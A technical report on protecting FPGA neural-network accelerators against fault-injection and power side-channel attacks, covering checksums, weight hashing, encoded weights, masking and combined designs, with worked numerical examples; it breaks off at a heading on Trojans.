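Most of a neural network's work is multiplying inputs by weights and adding the products, and these operations allow a much cheaper check. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], x = [5, 6]

The outputs are 1×5 + 2×6 = 17 and 3×5 + 4×6 = 39, which add up to 56. The columns of W add up to [4, 6], and 4×5 + 6×6 is also 56, so the column sums give the same total without computing either output. The designer works out the column sums in advance, and the accelerator compares the two totals during each inference.

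If a fault changes 39 to 47, the outputs add up to 64 instead of 56, so the test detects it. If a fault instead swaps the outputs, giving [39, 17], the sum is still 56 and the test does not detect it, although a classifier would now choose the wrong class.

A weighted checksum detects the swap. It counts the first row once and the second row twice, so the column sums become [7, 10] and the expected total is 7×5 + 10×6 = 95. The swapped outputs give 39 + 2×17 = 73.

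The two checksums can also correct a single wrong output. When 39 becomes 47, the plain sum is too high by 8 and the weighted sum by 16. The ratio of 16 to 8 is 2, which shows that the second output is wrong, and subtracting 8 restores it. *FT-CNN* (2020) uses plain and index-weighted sums in this way to detect and correct errors in convolution layers, where whole filters take the place of the rows of W.

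For a layer with m outputs, each checksum adds about 1/m to the number of multiplications. That is 50% in the example, but only 1.6% for a convolution layer with 64 filters. The true overhead is somewhat higher because the sums are larger than the individual weights, so the extra multipliers have to be wider than the ordinary ones. The sum of 64 eight-bit weights can take 14 bits, or 20 if the weights are first multiplied by 1, 2 and so on up to 64.

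Some errors pass both tests. If three neighbouring outputs change by +1, −2 and +1, both sums stay the same. A random fault is unlikely to produce this pattern, and someone causing timing faults has little control over the wrong values, but an attacker who can choose the values could produce it deliberately. Keeping the row weights secret would make that much harder.

*FT-CNN* and Hari and colleagues designed their checks for accidental hardware errors. The checks carry over to attacks because the arithmetic is the same whatever turned 39 into 47. They should also catch the effects of a laser that flips a stored bit, which a path-delay sensor could miss. *SoWaF* (2021) describes an FPGA Trojan that intermittently shuffles a network's weights and feature maps (the arrays of numbers passed between layers). A weighted checksum could catch such a shuffle in the outputs if the attacker has not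 also altered the checker.

The checker runs on the same power supply as the circuit it checks. An error in the checker's arithmetic will usually cause a false alarm, which is inconvenient but safe. A fault in the final comparison is more dangerous, because one wrong bit could turn "fail" into "pass". The accelerator should therefore withhold each result until it receives a multi-bit pass signal.

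### Where the check must sit

A checksum detects only errors that occur before it checks the outputs. In *Precision Strike*, Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) attacked an FPGA accelerator at its last step, argmax, which picks the class with the highest score. A single clock glitch during the comparison of scores made the circuit skip a chosen class, with a success rate of 80 to 87%. Accuracy fell from 94.7% to between 7.7% and 14.7%, presumably measured on images of the attacked class, since the attack did not affect other classes.

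In the worked example, this glitch would leave the scores at 17 and 39 but make the accelerator report the first class. Both checksums would pass. The accelerator therefore needs another check after argmax, such as comparing the reported class's score with all the others, which takes nine comparisons for ten classes. This check should run a little later than the original comparison so that one glitch cannot affect both.

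The same problem arises between layers. In *DeepBaR*, Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues (2024) plant a backdoor during training by injecting faults that force ReLU outputs to zero. They do this mainly by making a processor skip an instruction, but they note that resetting a register on an FPGA would have the same effect. If 39 becomes 0 after the checksum has passed, the next layer receives [17, 0]. That layer's checksum uses the same wrong input, so it does not detect the error. Computing ReLU twice would catch the error and takes little computation, because ReLU only checks whether each number is negative. To detect changes to the values while they are in memory, the accelerator can add them up when it writes them and again when it reads them, then compare the sums.

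A checksum can also fail because it is applied too late. An accelerator with eight-bit weights usually adds its products in a wider register, then scales and rounds the total. The checksum equation holds for the wide totals but generally not for the rounded ones. Hari and colleagues dealt with this problem on software platforms that use reduced precision and fuse several layers into one operation, which never exposes the intermediate results. On an FPGA, the designer can connect the check directly to the wide registers, at least if the accelerator's source code is available.

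### Defences tested against clock glitches

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clock Glitch Fault Attacks on Deep Neural Networks and Their Countermeasures*, protect softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. In their attack, a glitch ended softmax's first loop after one class. Like the attackers in *DeepStrike*, they used the power trace to time the glitch. Every other class received a probability of zero, so almost every image was classified as class 0, and the accuracy of a digit classifier fell from 95.88% to 16.09%.

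The countermeasure checks that each loop has run the right number of times and that the probabilities add up to 1. After the attack, the stored probabilities are 1, 0, 0 and so on, which still add up to 1, so the protected program recalculates each class's exponential before dividing. The total then comes out above 1.

In a test with 10,000 images, the program detected 9,256 faults. Of the other 744 images, the network classified 719 correctly and misclassified 25, which the team attributes to the network's ordinary mistakes. The protected softmax took 89% longer, but softmax is a small part of an inference. The team also protected sigmoid, the equivalent function for two classes, by inverting its output and comparing the result with the original input. This check detected every fault.

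The experiments used a Cortex-M4 microcontroller, and the authors say that other hardware, including FPGAs, needs further study. An FPGA accelerator has no loop instruction to skip, but it has counters that control how many outputs it processes, and a designer could check those in the same way. The probability test is less useful for accelerators that use argmax instead of softmax. It would also miss two swapped probabilities, for the same reason that the plain checksum misses two swapped outputs.

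*Enhancing DNN Accelerator Integrity via Selective and Permuted Recomputation* (Ordoñez and Yang, 2024) tests a defence on AMD's processing unit, running on the FPGA of a Kria KV260 board. The unit computes the final layer in a fixed order, 8 to 16 classes at a time. In an earlier attack, this order let the attacker steer the wrong answer by timing a glitch to give false scores to particular classes. A glitch of ten clock cycles caused 80 to 90% of inputs to be classified within the chosen range of classes.

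The defence changes the order for each inference. With g groups of classes, the group computed at step i is

(a + i × s) mod g

where a is a random starting point and s a step size that shares no common factor with g. For eight groups with a = 6 and s = 5, the order is 6, 3, 0, 5, 2, 7, 4, 1. A network with 1,000 classes in groups of eight has 125 groups, so a glitch that covers one group and always comes at the same moment would hit a particular group about once in 125 inferences.

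After a random delay, the accelerator then recomputes only the groups that contain suspiciously high scores. If the two results differ, it either keeps the value closer to zero or computes the group a third time and takes the median. On three ImageNet networks, this restored 90 to 95% of the original accuracy and added less than 1.61% to the runtime.

The low overhead depends on a narrow threat model. Ordoñez and Yang assume the attacker will not glitch the whole final layer, and leave earlier layers unprotected. Their rule also checks for scores that are too high. If a fault lowered the score of 39 in the worked example to 10, the first class would win with 17, and the rule might not flag anything. They found that low faulty values seldom change the prediction, but an attacker who could produce them reliably could bypass the defence. The random order is also a form of shuffling and may make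 eavesdropping on the final layer slightly harder, though Ordoñez and Yang did not measure this.

*An Energy-efficient Neural Network Accelerator With Improved Resilience Against Fault Attacks* describes a custom chip that protects against both wrong weights and wrong computations. Lightweight cryptographic circuits verify the model and also detect clock glitches and electromagnetic pulses. This detection only shows that a disturbance reached those circuits and does not test a layer's outputs, as a checksum does.

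### When the weights are wrong

A changed weight, unlike a fault in a multiplier, lasts until someone reloads the weights. Repeating the inference therefore gives the same wrong answer, and comparing the two results does not reveal the error.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, compute a short signature of a layer's weights before deployment and compare it with a fresh one during each inference. They use the Pearson hash, which processes one byte at a time:

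h_new = T[h_old ⊕ x]

Here x is the next byte, ⊕ combines two bytes bit by bit (XOR), and T is a table containing the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. Changing one weight always changes the final hash, but changes to several weights have a 1 in 256 chance of cancelling out. The defender hashes the weights in a secret order, so the attacker cannot work out which changes would cancel.

HASHTAG saves time by hashing only the layers where attacks do the most damage. It detected all 50 attacks on each of six networks by hashing one to five layers. It raised no false alarms, because unchanged weights always give the same hash. The signatures and tables needed at most 1.3 KB, and hashing took under 1% of the inference time on an embedded board with a graphics processor.

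The 100% figure is partly due to the attack not trying to avoid the hashed layers. Under the threat model, the attacker may know which layers these are, but the experiments used a standard attack that targets the most damaging bits. An attacker who changed only unhashed weights would leave every signature unchanged. Hashing all 53 layers of MobileNetV2 would close this gap. This would need about 14 KB, or far less if the layers shared one table, but the hashing would take longer.

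The method could be too slow on an FPGA, where Javaheripi and Koushanfar did not test it, because each step of the hash needs the result of the previous one. At 300 MHz and one byte per cycle, hashing the 23 million weights of ResNet-50 would take 77 ms. Sixteen parallel hashes would reduce this to about 5 ms.

DeepNcode, by Velčický and colleagues, makes weights harder to change instead of checking them afterwards. It replaces each weight with a longer codeword, chosen so that turning one valid codeword into another takes many bit flips. Changing 5 to −3 can take one flip in the format computers normally use for small integers, but takes seven in the paper's example. With this encoding, successful attacks needed up to 7.6 times as many flips for networks with four-bit weights and up to 12.4 times as many for eight-bit weights.

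DeepNcode's encoding increases storage by 50 to 125%. An accelerator that keeps its weights in external memory would also have to transfer that much more data, unless it decodes them before the transfer. DeepNcode assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the decoder, which is reasonable for a program in flash memory. On an FPGA, the decoder would be a circuit, so a voltage drop could make it fail.

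### Errors made on the way to the chip

The attack in *Deep-Dup* corrupts weights during their transfer from external memory, leaving the stored copy correct. A 50 ns voltage drop makes the receiver record one package twice and lose the next. On a ZCU104 board, with 13.38% of the FPGA's resources available to the attacker, the attack succeeded in 85% of attempts with ordinary ring oscillators and 59% with a version that uses latches.

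The attack uses a search algorithm that tries candidate packages and keeps the most damaging. Duplicating one package reduced MobileNetV2's ImageNet accuracy from 70.79% to 0.19%. In a test on the FPGA, an attacker with no knowledge of the model's weights or architecture had to duplicate 26 packages to make ResNet-50 misclassify every ostrich image.

HASHTAG would miss this attack if it hashed the weights in external memory, which the attack does not change. If it hashed the weights as received on the chip, it would very probably catch the duplication, because the Pearson hash depends on order. DeepNcode would miss the duplication in either place, because a duplicated package consists of valid codewords, which its decoder accepts. Check bits attached to each package would also miss it unless they included the package's position in the sequence.

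Suppose the weights 1, 2, 3, 4 in the worked example travel one at a time and the receiver records the 2 twice. The matrix becomes [[1, 2], [2, 4]] and the outputs become 17 and 34. These add up to 51, but the original column sums give 56, so the test detects the error. If the accelerator calculated the column sums from the weights it had received, it would also get 51, and the test would not detect the error. The column sums must therefore come from the original model and reach the chip by a route the attacker cannot disturb.

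| Check | Weight changed in external memory | Package duplicated in transfer | Error in a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second run with the same on-chip weights | misses | misses | catches, unless both runs fail alike |
| Second run after reloading the weights | misses | catches, unless both transfers fail alike | catches, unless both runs fail alike |
| Hash of the weights in external memory | catches in hashed layers | misses | misses |
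| Hash of the weights received on the chip | catches in hashed layers | catches in hashed layers | misses |
| Encoded weights | makes the change harder | misses | misses |
| Checksum with original column sums | catches most that affect the output | catches most that affect the output | catches most |

These entries are inferred from how the methods work, since neither the HASHTAG nor the DeepNcode team tested its defence against weight duplication. The *Deep-Dup* team tested several other defences. Keeping ResNet-20's three most sensitive layers on the chip only raised the number of duplications needed for a targeted attack from 14 to 29, because the search found other weights to attack. An adaptive attacker might similarly target weights outside HASHTAG's selected layers. Sending the weights in a new random order each time worked better, leaving 53.3% accuracy after 180 attempts, compared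 with 10.94% after 28 attempts without protection. The team expects this to fail against an attacker who fully knows the network and the transfer scheme, and cites energy use of up to nine times the unprotected level.

Voltage sensors may miss attacks like *Deep-Dup*, because the voltage drops it caused were mostly smaller than those caused by the object detector YOLOv2 in normal operation. A checksum tests the data, so detection does not depend on the size of the voltage drop.

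The right response depends on where the error occurred. After a fault in a multiplier, running the inference again is enough. After a faulty transfer, the accelerator must first reload the weights, and if the weights in external memory are wrong, it needs a clean copy from elsewhere. Getting the same checksum discrepancy again on the same input would suggest that the weights are at fault.

### How much error to allow

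Because networks tolerate many small errors, a designer may not want to repeat a computation after every discrepancy. Checks on floating-point arithmetic must allow small differences, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. In an integer accelerator, the check can require exact equality if it compares the totals before rounding.

If the designer accepts differences of up to 10, the change from 39 to 47 in the worked example passes the check. It does no harm, because the second class still has the highest score. But if the correct scores were 35 and 39, adding 8 to the first would also pass, and it would change the answer. In the final layer, the threshold should therefore depend on the gap between the highest scores. Earlier layers have no such simple measure, because later layers can amplify a small error or remove it.

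Average tolerance is a poor guide to a safe threshold. In *Deep-Dup*, 100 randomly chosen duplications reduced VGG-11's accuracy only from 90.23% to 90.04%, whereas 77 chosen by the search reduced it to 10.94%. Tolerance also depends on a network's size, architecture and training, and small networks may have little, as Tajik and Ganji (2020) note in *Artificial Neural Networks and Fault Injection Attacks*. The survey *Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* (2022) also describes protection within the model as insufficient, because there are too many possible fault combinations for designers to anticipate.

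A loose threshold is most helpful to an attacker who can choose exact changes, for example with Rowhammer, and keep each one below the limit. It is less helpful to an attacker using voltage or clock glitches, who can control when an error occurs but has little control over its size. Ordoñez and Yang observed faulty scores close to the largest and smallest possible values, which even a fairly loose threshold would catch.

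If the threshold is so strict that every discrepancy triggers a second run, an attacker can slow the service by causing harmless errors. An integer accelerator can avoid this by using separate thresholds for logging a discrepancy and for repeating the inference. Its discrepancy is exactly zero when the hardware works correctly, so any other value is worth logging, even when the error is too small to justify a second run.

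## Masking secrets, and combining it with fault detection

Masking protects secret values from an attacker who measures the circuit's power use, which checksums and repeated runs cannot do. The circuit splits each secret value into random parts, called shares, and processes them separately, so no single number in the circuit has a fixed relation to the secret. Hiding keeps that relation but makes it harder to detect.

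An accelerator that has to withstand both side-channel attacks and fault injection seems to need both masking and a fault check. Cryptographers have built many such combinations, and several failed because the check leaked the secrets that masking was meant to hide.

### The security condition

Arithmetic masking splits a secret into two numbers that add up to it. Suppose a circuit works modulo 256, so numbers start again at 0 after 255. To mask the value 5, it generates a random number, say 200, and stores 200 and 61, which add up to 261, or 5 modulo 256. For the next inference it might store 13 and 248. Either number alone is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 255, whatever the secret is. Boolean masking uses XOR instead of addition, so a secret bit of 1 is stored as either 0 and 1 or 1 and 0.

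*Combined Threshold Implementation* (Feldtkeller, Richter-Brockmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard security condition. The attacker chooses up to d wires and learns their exact values. The circuit is secure if someone who does not know the secret could generate readings with the same distribution, because the readings then contain no information about the secret. Two shares can be enough for d = 1, called first-order security, but d = 2 requires at least three.

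A power trace gives much less information than this, but the condition is still a useful guide. To break first-order masking, the attacker has to combine the noisy leakage of two shares in a second-order attack. *Divided We Stand, United We Fall*, by Saha, Bag and colleagues, states that the number of measurements needed grows almost exponentially with the order. A second-order attack can still be easy if there is little noise.

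A circuit can add masked values, or multiply them by a known constant, one share at a time. Multiplying two masked values is harder. If the bits a and b have shares a₀, a₁ and b₀, b₁, then

a·b = a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀ ⊕ a₁b₁

and the circuit has to combine the four products without revealing a or b on the way. It does this by mixing in a fresh random bit. Even then, signals can arrive in the wrong order. If a₀b₀ and a₀b₁ meet before the random bit arrives, the wire briefly carries a₀·(b₀ ⊕ b₁), which is a₀·b. Engineers call this short-lived wrong signal a glitch, although no attacker causes it. On an FPGA the arrival order depends on placement and wiring, so designers add flip-flops that hold the signals back until all of them are ready.

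A *threshold implementation* avoids the problem by requiring the logic for each output share to leave out at least one share of every input. With three shares, one output share of a·b is a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁. These signals cannot reveal a or b, whatever order they arrive in, because a₀ and b₀ are missing. Of the other two output shares, one leaves out a₁ and b₁, and the other leaves out a₂ and b₂.

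### Masked accelerators and their cost

In *MaskedNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020) masked a handwritten-digit classifier whose weights are all +1 or −1. The circuit protects the secret weights by masking the pixels. It splits each pixel into a random number and the pixel minus that number, then sends both through the same tree of adders, one after the other. An attacker who knows the image can no longer predict the sums, so they cannot test guesses about the weights.

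On a Kintex-7 FPGA, a first-order attack succeeded after 200 traces with the random number generator switched off and failed after 100,000 with it on. A second-order attack on the activation function needed only about 3,700 traces, so the masks raised the number of traces needed about 18 times for an attacker willing to use it. Dubey and colleagues point out that their board had very little noise and that a real device would require more traces.

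The figure of 200 also does not apply to the second stage of the unprotected adder tree, where recovering weights took roughly 45,000 traces in the same paper. The test with 100,000 traces is therefore weaker evidence of how well masking protects that stage.

MaskedNet also had a leak that ciphers rarely have. Most ciphers use modular arithmetic, but this network subtracted the random number from the pixel without wrapping, so the result could be negative. The difference is positive 75% of the time when the pixel is above 128 and 25% of the time when it is below, so the sign bit reveals information about the pixel. The team protected the sign bit with dual-rail logic, a form of hiding, but a statistical test still detected its value after 40,000 traces.

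*BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) avoids the sign problem by building the whole network from XOR gates and masked AND gates. A 20-bit addition takes 100 clock cycles, but the circuit rotates through 101 neurons to keep the adder busy, so an inference takes only 3.5% longer than without masking. However, the masked design uses 9,833 lookup tables on a Spartan-6 FPGA instead of 1,833, and two-thirds of the extra tables store unfinished sums.

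The standard leakage test found no first-order leakage in 2 million traces, except while the circuit was loading the pixels. The team attributes this leakage to the input and says that it does not expose the weights. It still matters to a user whose image is private, but BoMaNet's threat model excludes input privacy. The attack that reconstructed ImageNet photographs from voltage readings used activity in the first layer, where BoMaNet still handles the pixels unmasked.

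Collecting those 2 million traces took a week, and producing one plot of the test results took three days. Dubey and colleagues estimate that collecting 100 million traces, a number used in an evaluation of AES, would take about a year. An attacker who records only a small part of each inference would process less data than the evaluators did, but would still have to wait for each inference to finish.

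BoMaNet's area multiplied by its delay is about 100 times MaskedNet's by the team's estimate. Most of that gap existed before masking, because BoMaNet started from a slow circuit with a single adder and MaskedNet from a highly parallel one. Compared with its own unmasked version, each design pays roughly five to six times as much in area multiplied by delay. MaskedNet pays in both area and time, with 2.7 times the lookup tables and 2.3 times the clock cycles. (Its abstract attaches the larger multiple to latency, which contradicts the detailed results.)

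Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021), in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, replaced BoMaNet's adder with one that takes 31 cycles and started each layer's computation at a random neuron. With this shuffling, a second-order test found no leakage in 3 million traces. Another adder halved the product of area and delay again, but first-order leakage appeared after 270,000 traces.

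A later design, ModuloNET, returns to arithmetic masking but runs the network itself in modular arithmetic, so the sign bit no longer causes a leak. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024) reports that ModuloNET needs 42.6% fewer lookup tables than earlier protected designs and showed first-order security in up to 1 million traces.

| Design | Leakage in tests | Cost |
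|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet | first-order attacks failed at 100,000 traces; sign bit detectable after 40,000; second-order attack succeeded at 3,700 | 2.7× lookup tables, 2.3× clock cycles |
| BoMaNet | no first-order leakage in 2 million traces once the pixels had loaded | 5.4× lookup tables, 1.03× clock cycles |
| BoMaNet with new adder and shuffling | no second-order leakage in 3 million traces | 4.7× area times delay for masking alone |
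| ModuloNET | no first-order leakage in 1 million traces, but leakage when heated | 42.6% fewer lookup tables than earlier protected designs |

Masking assumes that each share leaks independently of the others. *Bake It Till You Make It* (Mehta, Hashemi and colleagues, 2024) reports that heating an FPGA running ModuloNET broke this assumption and produced first-order leakage that an attacker could exploit. The masking logic was unchanged, so a proof about the logic would not have revealed the problem. A physical attacker can control temperature, so a leakage test at room temperature covers only part of the threat.

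Masking can add less area on a custom chip than on an FPGA. *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures* describes a 28 nm chip that protects inputs as well as weights. It uses 64% more area than an unprotected version and 5.5 times the energy. Maji (2022), who worked on the design, shows that it splits each value into three Boolean shares. The area figure would not apply directly to an FPGA, where even a small logic function occupies part of a lookup table and the flip-flops come in fixed numbers.

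Athanasiou et al. (2022), in *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks*, designed masked operations and proved that they remain secure when joined into a network. This proof matters because two masked circuits that are each secure can leak when one feeds the other. The masked operations made inference 2 to 5 times slower.

*Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026) lists masking among the defences for chips that run language models outside the data centre. These models are much larger than MaskedNet and BoMaNet, which classify images of 28 by 28 pixels. A language model's attention layers also multiply one set of calculated values by another. If both sets are split into two shares, one matrix multiplication becomes four.

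Masking conceals the weights but not the architecture, which MaskedNet and BoMaNet treat as public. A fault attacker like the one in *DeepStrike* could therefore still use the boundaries between layers to time an attack.

### Reading a frozen circuit

The security condition limits the attacker to d wires. The Chypnosis attack removes that limit by stopping the clock, which lets the attacker read one register after another while nothing changes. The first share, 200, reveals nothing about the secret by itself, but an attacker who then reads the second, 61, can add the two and get the secret, 5. In a running circuit, new random shares would have replaced both before the second reading.

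Adding shares helps much less against an attacker who reads values from a frozen chip than against power analysis. Each extra share sharply increases the number of power traces an attacker has to combine, but on a frozen chip it adds only one more value to read, and the attacker can repeat each reading until the noise averages out.

The weights in MaskedNet and BoMaNet are easier to steal this way than a masked cipher key is. Both designs mask the data passing through the network but store the weights unmasked, so reading a frozen memory block would reveal the weights without any need to combine shares. BoMaNet assumes that the memory is protected.

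### Masking does not detect faults

Every pair of numbers is a valid masked value. If a fault changes 61 to 69, the pair 200 and 69 adds up to 13 modulo 256, and the circuit continues with 13 instead of 5. The error is the same size as it would be without masking. Boolean masking behaves the same way, since flipping a bit in one share flips that bit of the secret. Dubey and colleagues exclude fault attacks from the threat models of both BoMaNet and its successor.

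The masks do make some faults less predictable. An attacker who forces one share to 0 changes the secret to a random number. Timing faults depend on the data, and the shares differ in every run, so the same voltage drop will probably not cause the same error twice. This would hinder an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, but not one who will accept any wrong answer.

Masking also helps a defender who runs each inference twice and compares the results. Using fresh shares for the second run activates different signal paths, so a timing fault is less likely to produce the same wrong result both times. A laser that flips the same bit of the same share in both runs would still defeat the comparison.

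A fault can also turn masking off. In MaskedNet's control experiment, the first-order attack needed only 200 traces when the random number generator was not running. Voltage attacks have already biased random number generators on a shared FPGA. BoMaNet's generator is a digital stream cipher and might respond differently, but a fault that froze its output would have the same effect as switching it off. No checksum would detect the problem, because the shares would still add up to the right values and the network would still give the right answer, so the generator needs its own health check.

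### Checks that leak

The obvious way to detect faults in a masked circuit is to add check bits, such as a parity bit, which records whether a number has an odd or even count of ones. A parity bit calculated from the unmasked value leaks information about the secret, however careful the masking is elsewhere. In a network with one-bit activations, that parity bit equals the activation. A safe design calculates the parity of each Boolean share and keeps the two results separate.

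Even without masking, check bits may help a power attacker because they depend on the same secret and add to the signal. Regazzoni, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2008), in *Can knowledge regarding the presence of countermeasures against fault attacks simplify power attacks...?*, simulated the AES S-box, the cipher's nonlinear substitution step. With artificial noise added, the correct key stood out after 160 traces with no check bits, 130 with one parity bit, and 100 with a two-bit check (the remainder after division by 3). Knowing about the check gave the attacker little further advantage.

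Říha, Miškovský and colleagues, in *Influence of Fault-Tolerance Techniques on Power-Analysis Resistance of Cryptographic Design*, measured real traces and found no such effect. They ran six versions of AES on an Altera Cyclone III FPGA and attacked each with 50 sets of traces. The attack on the unprotected version needed a median of 850 traces. Parity raised the median to 950 and tripling each round of the cipher raised it to 900, while tripling the whole cipher lowered it to 812. The two versions that repeated the computation in time had medians of 1,025 and 1,037, but the oscilloscope recorded those longer runs at a third of the resolution. The team considers all the differences statistically insignificant.

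The two results are compatible if the size of the check relative to the rest of the circuit matters. Regazzoni and colleagues simulated one S-box, where two check bits are a large addition to eight data bits. Říha and colleagues measured a complete cipher, whose other activity could hide that of the parity circuits. They also cite another FPGA experiment that found a negative effect. The evidence supports retesting for leakage after adding a check, but not a rule that every check bit makes an attack easier.

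A neural-network checksum is small compared with its layer, so its extra signal should also be small. The danger lies more in what the checksum contains. In the earlier example with W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], an attacker who recovers the column sums [4, 6] knows that the first column adds up to 4. If the attacker also recovers the weighted sums [7, 10], the equations

w₁ + w₂ = 4 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 7

give the whole column, 1 and 3. A layer with 64 outputs would still have 62 unknowns per column. Designers should nevertheless treat the column sums as part of the secret model.

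### Faults that change nothing

Some of the most effective attacks on masked ciphers use faults that leave the output correct. Take the masked AND gate again and suppose that an attacker flips a₀ just before it enters the two products that use it. The output changes by

b₀ ⊕ b₁ = b

If b is 0, nothing changes, but if b is 1, the result is wrong and a check raises an alarm. The attacker can therefore learn the unmasked value of b from whether the alarm is raised, without reading either of its shares.

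Cryptographers call a fault that changes nothing *ineffective*. In a *statistical ineffective fault attack* (SIFA), the attacker attempts a fault in many runs and collects the outputs that are still correct. In these runs, some internal values occur more often than they should. For a cipher, the attacker guesses part of the key, calculates backwards from the outputs, and keeps the guess that makes this bias clearest. Toprakhisar, Nikova and Nikov report in *Picking up the Fallen Mask* that researchers introduced SIFA in 2018 and soon used it to defeat simple combinations of masking and redundancy.

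Suppressing wrong outputs does not help, because the attacker uses the correct ones. One remedy is to correct errors as soon as they occur. Another is to design the circuit so that every fault changes the output, whatever the data. Every fault then triggers the alarm, so the alarm reveals nothing about the data.

Saha and colleagues defeated examples of both remedies by measuring power during the fault. When one input bit of an S-box flips, the pattern of changed output bits depends on the other inputs. In the three-bit S-box they analyse, this pattern reveals two of the three bits. The detection or correction circuit has to process the pattern, so its power consumption leaks the pattern even if the circuit works only on masked data. They demonstrated the attack on masked software with a laser and real power measurements. For hardware, they simulated both the faults and the power traces.

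### What carries over from ciphers to networks

These experiments were on ciphers, where an attacker can guess a few key bits and calculate backwards from the output. The statistical part of SIFA depends on this, so it does not transfer directly to classifiers. A classifier usually returns only a label or a few scores, from which nobody can reconstruct the values in an earlier layer.

The underlying leak does transfer. Suppose a neuron's total is −20 and a fault changes it to −12. ReLU turns both numbers into 0, so a check placed after ReLU misses the fault. If the total were 20, the same fault would raise an alarm, so the attacker can learn from the alarm whether the neuron was active. A checksum on the totals before ReLU detects the error in both cases, so the attacker learns nothing about the sign from its alarm. This is another reason to check the wide totals directly, although ReLU then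 needs separate protection.

Zero weights cause a similar leak. A fault in an input does not change the product if the weight is 0, so the absence of a checksum alarm can reveal which weights the designer removed to save computation. The attacker has to fault a single multiplier to learn this. A laser might be precise enough, but a voltage drop usually disturbs many multipliers at once.

Keeping the alarm signal internal is not enough to hide an alarm, because the accelerator's behaviour also reveals it. If the accelerator repeats every failed inference, the user waits longer, and a co-tenant may see a second burst of power. Running every inference twice would remove the difference in time but double the computation.

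### Designs that combine both defences

Toprakhisar and colleagues list several cipher designs that combine masking with fault detection. ParTI adds an error-detecting code to a threshold implementation and splits the check bits into shares too. CAPA and M&M attach a secret authentication tag to the data, so an attacker who changes a value would have to guess the matching tag. StaTI arranges the circuit so that the effect of a fault does not depend on the secret, so one check at the end is enough.

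Such designs are easy to get wrong. RS-Mask, published in 2020, was supposed to resist ineffective faults by computing the S-box on randomised values. Toprakhisar and colleagues found several places where one fault still defeats it. In one case, the fault changes the output only if the S-box input is 0, so comparing runs with and without the fault reveals whether the input is 0. The flaw arose because RS-Mask treats zero differently from all other inputs. The team's repaired version uses one method for every input and has built-in duplication.

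Feldtkeller and colleagues offer a systematic construction with a proof. They replicate a masked circuit, then insert correction and fresh randomness where faults could otherwise bring shares together. They prefer correction to detection because the detection flag can leak and a circuit may keep processing faulty values before it stops.

Correcting k faulty gates takes 2k + 1 copies of an already masked circuit, and the overhead of masking grows with the square of the number of wires the attacker may read. For one wire and one faulty gate, the new circuits need up to 40% less area (in pipelined designs) and up to 40% fewer clock cycles than earlier combined designs, and some need no fresh random bits. These savings are for S-boxes and the AES cipher, and the earlier designs had very high overhead.

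As a rough estimate, three copies of BoMaNet would use 29,500 lookup tables, or 63% of its Spartan-6 FPGA, not counting the correction circuits. Without protection, the network took up 4% of the FPGA.

The proof also assumes that the attacker changes at most k gates. This is reasonable for a well-aimed laser, but a voltage drop slows every path on the chip and may cause many gates to fail together, in all three copies. Combined security against one faulty gate therefore does not guarantee protection against the attacks most practical on a shared FPGA.

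### A checksum for each share

Most of a network's work is linear, and linear calculations allow a much cheaper combination. The derivation below is this report's own and has not been tested on hardware. It masks the input of the earlier example and checks each share separately. With all arithmetic modulo 256, x = [5, 6] becomes

x₁ = [200, 17] and x₂ = [61, 245]

The accelerator multiplies each share by W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]. For the first share, this gives 200 + 2×17 = 234 and 3×200 + 4×17 = 668, which is 156 modulo 256. Using the column sums [4, 6], the total should be 4×200 + 6×17 = 902, which is 134 modulo 256. The two outputs add up to 390, which is also 134 modulo 256.

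| | Input | Output | Sum of outputs | Prediction from [4, 6] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share 1 | [200, 17] | [234, 156] | 134 | 134 |
| Share 2 | [61, 245] | [39, 139] | 178 | 178 |
| Both together (never computed) | [5, 6] | [17, 39] | 56 | 56 |

The test works because a checksum is itself a linear calculation. If c is a row of ones, then

c(Wxᵢ) = (cW)xᵢ (mod 256)

for each share xᵢ. If a fault changes 156 to 164, the first sum becomes 142 and no longer matches 134. The weighted checksum works in the same way and detects swapped outputs, with totals of 34 and 61 for the two shares.

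The checker must not add 134 and 178 and compare the sum with 56. Because 56 is 4×5 + 6×6, an unmasked function of the secret input, it would leak just as an unmasked parity bit does. As long as the two checks stay separate, each handles only one share, which is random and independent of x. An alarm caused by a fault in one share's calculation is also independent of x, so an ineffective fault there reveals nothing about the input.

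The scheme needs two matrix multiplications instead of one, plus the checksums. The numbers also become wider, because the modulus must be large enough to hold the final total. A convolution that adds 576 products of eight-bit numbers needs about 26 bits, so each share of an eight-bit input would also have 26 bits.

The main weakness is that W remains unmasked. Multiplying a random share by 1 or 3 gives an equally random result, with four ones among its eight bits on average. Multiplying by 2 always makes the last bit 0, which lowers the average to 3.5, and multiplying by 4 lowers it to 3. A first-order power attack could detect these differences. MaskedNet avoids this leak because its weights are all +1 or −1, which are odd.

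Ineffective faults expose the same property. If an attacker flips the top bit of the 17 before it is multiplied by 2, the input becomes 145, but the product is still 34 modulo 256 and the checksum detects nothing. With an odd weight, the product would change by 128 and the checksum would detect the fault. In this form, the scheme protects the user's input much better than the owner's model. Masking the weights as well would take four matrix multiplications, and the circuit would need new column sums whenever it changed the weight shares.

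Activation functions are the other limit, because they are not linear. Suppose a total is −3, or 253 modulo 256, with shares 100 and 153. ReLU should return 0. Applied to each share, it would keep 100 and turn 153, which represents −103, into 0, so the result would be 100. The circuit has to find the sign with a masked comparison, as BoMaNet does, and the checksum does not cover that step. Rounding and the final choice of a class cause the same problem. A designer could reserve the resource-intensive combined circuits for these operations and use the share-by-share checksum for the matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation.

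## Trojans and the trustworthiness of the design itself

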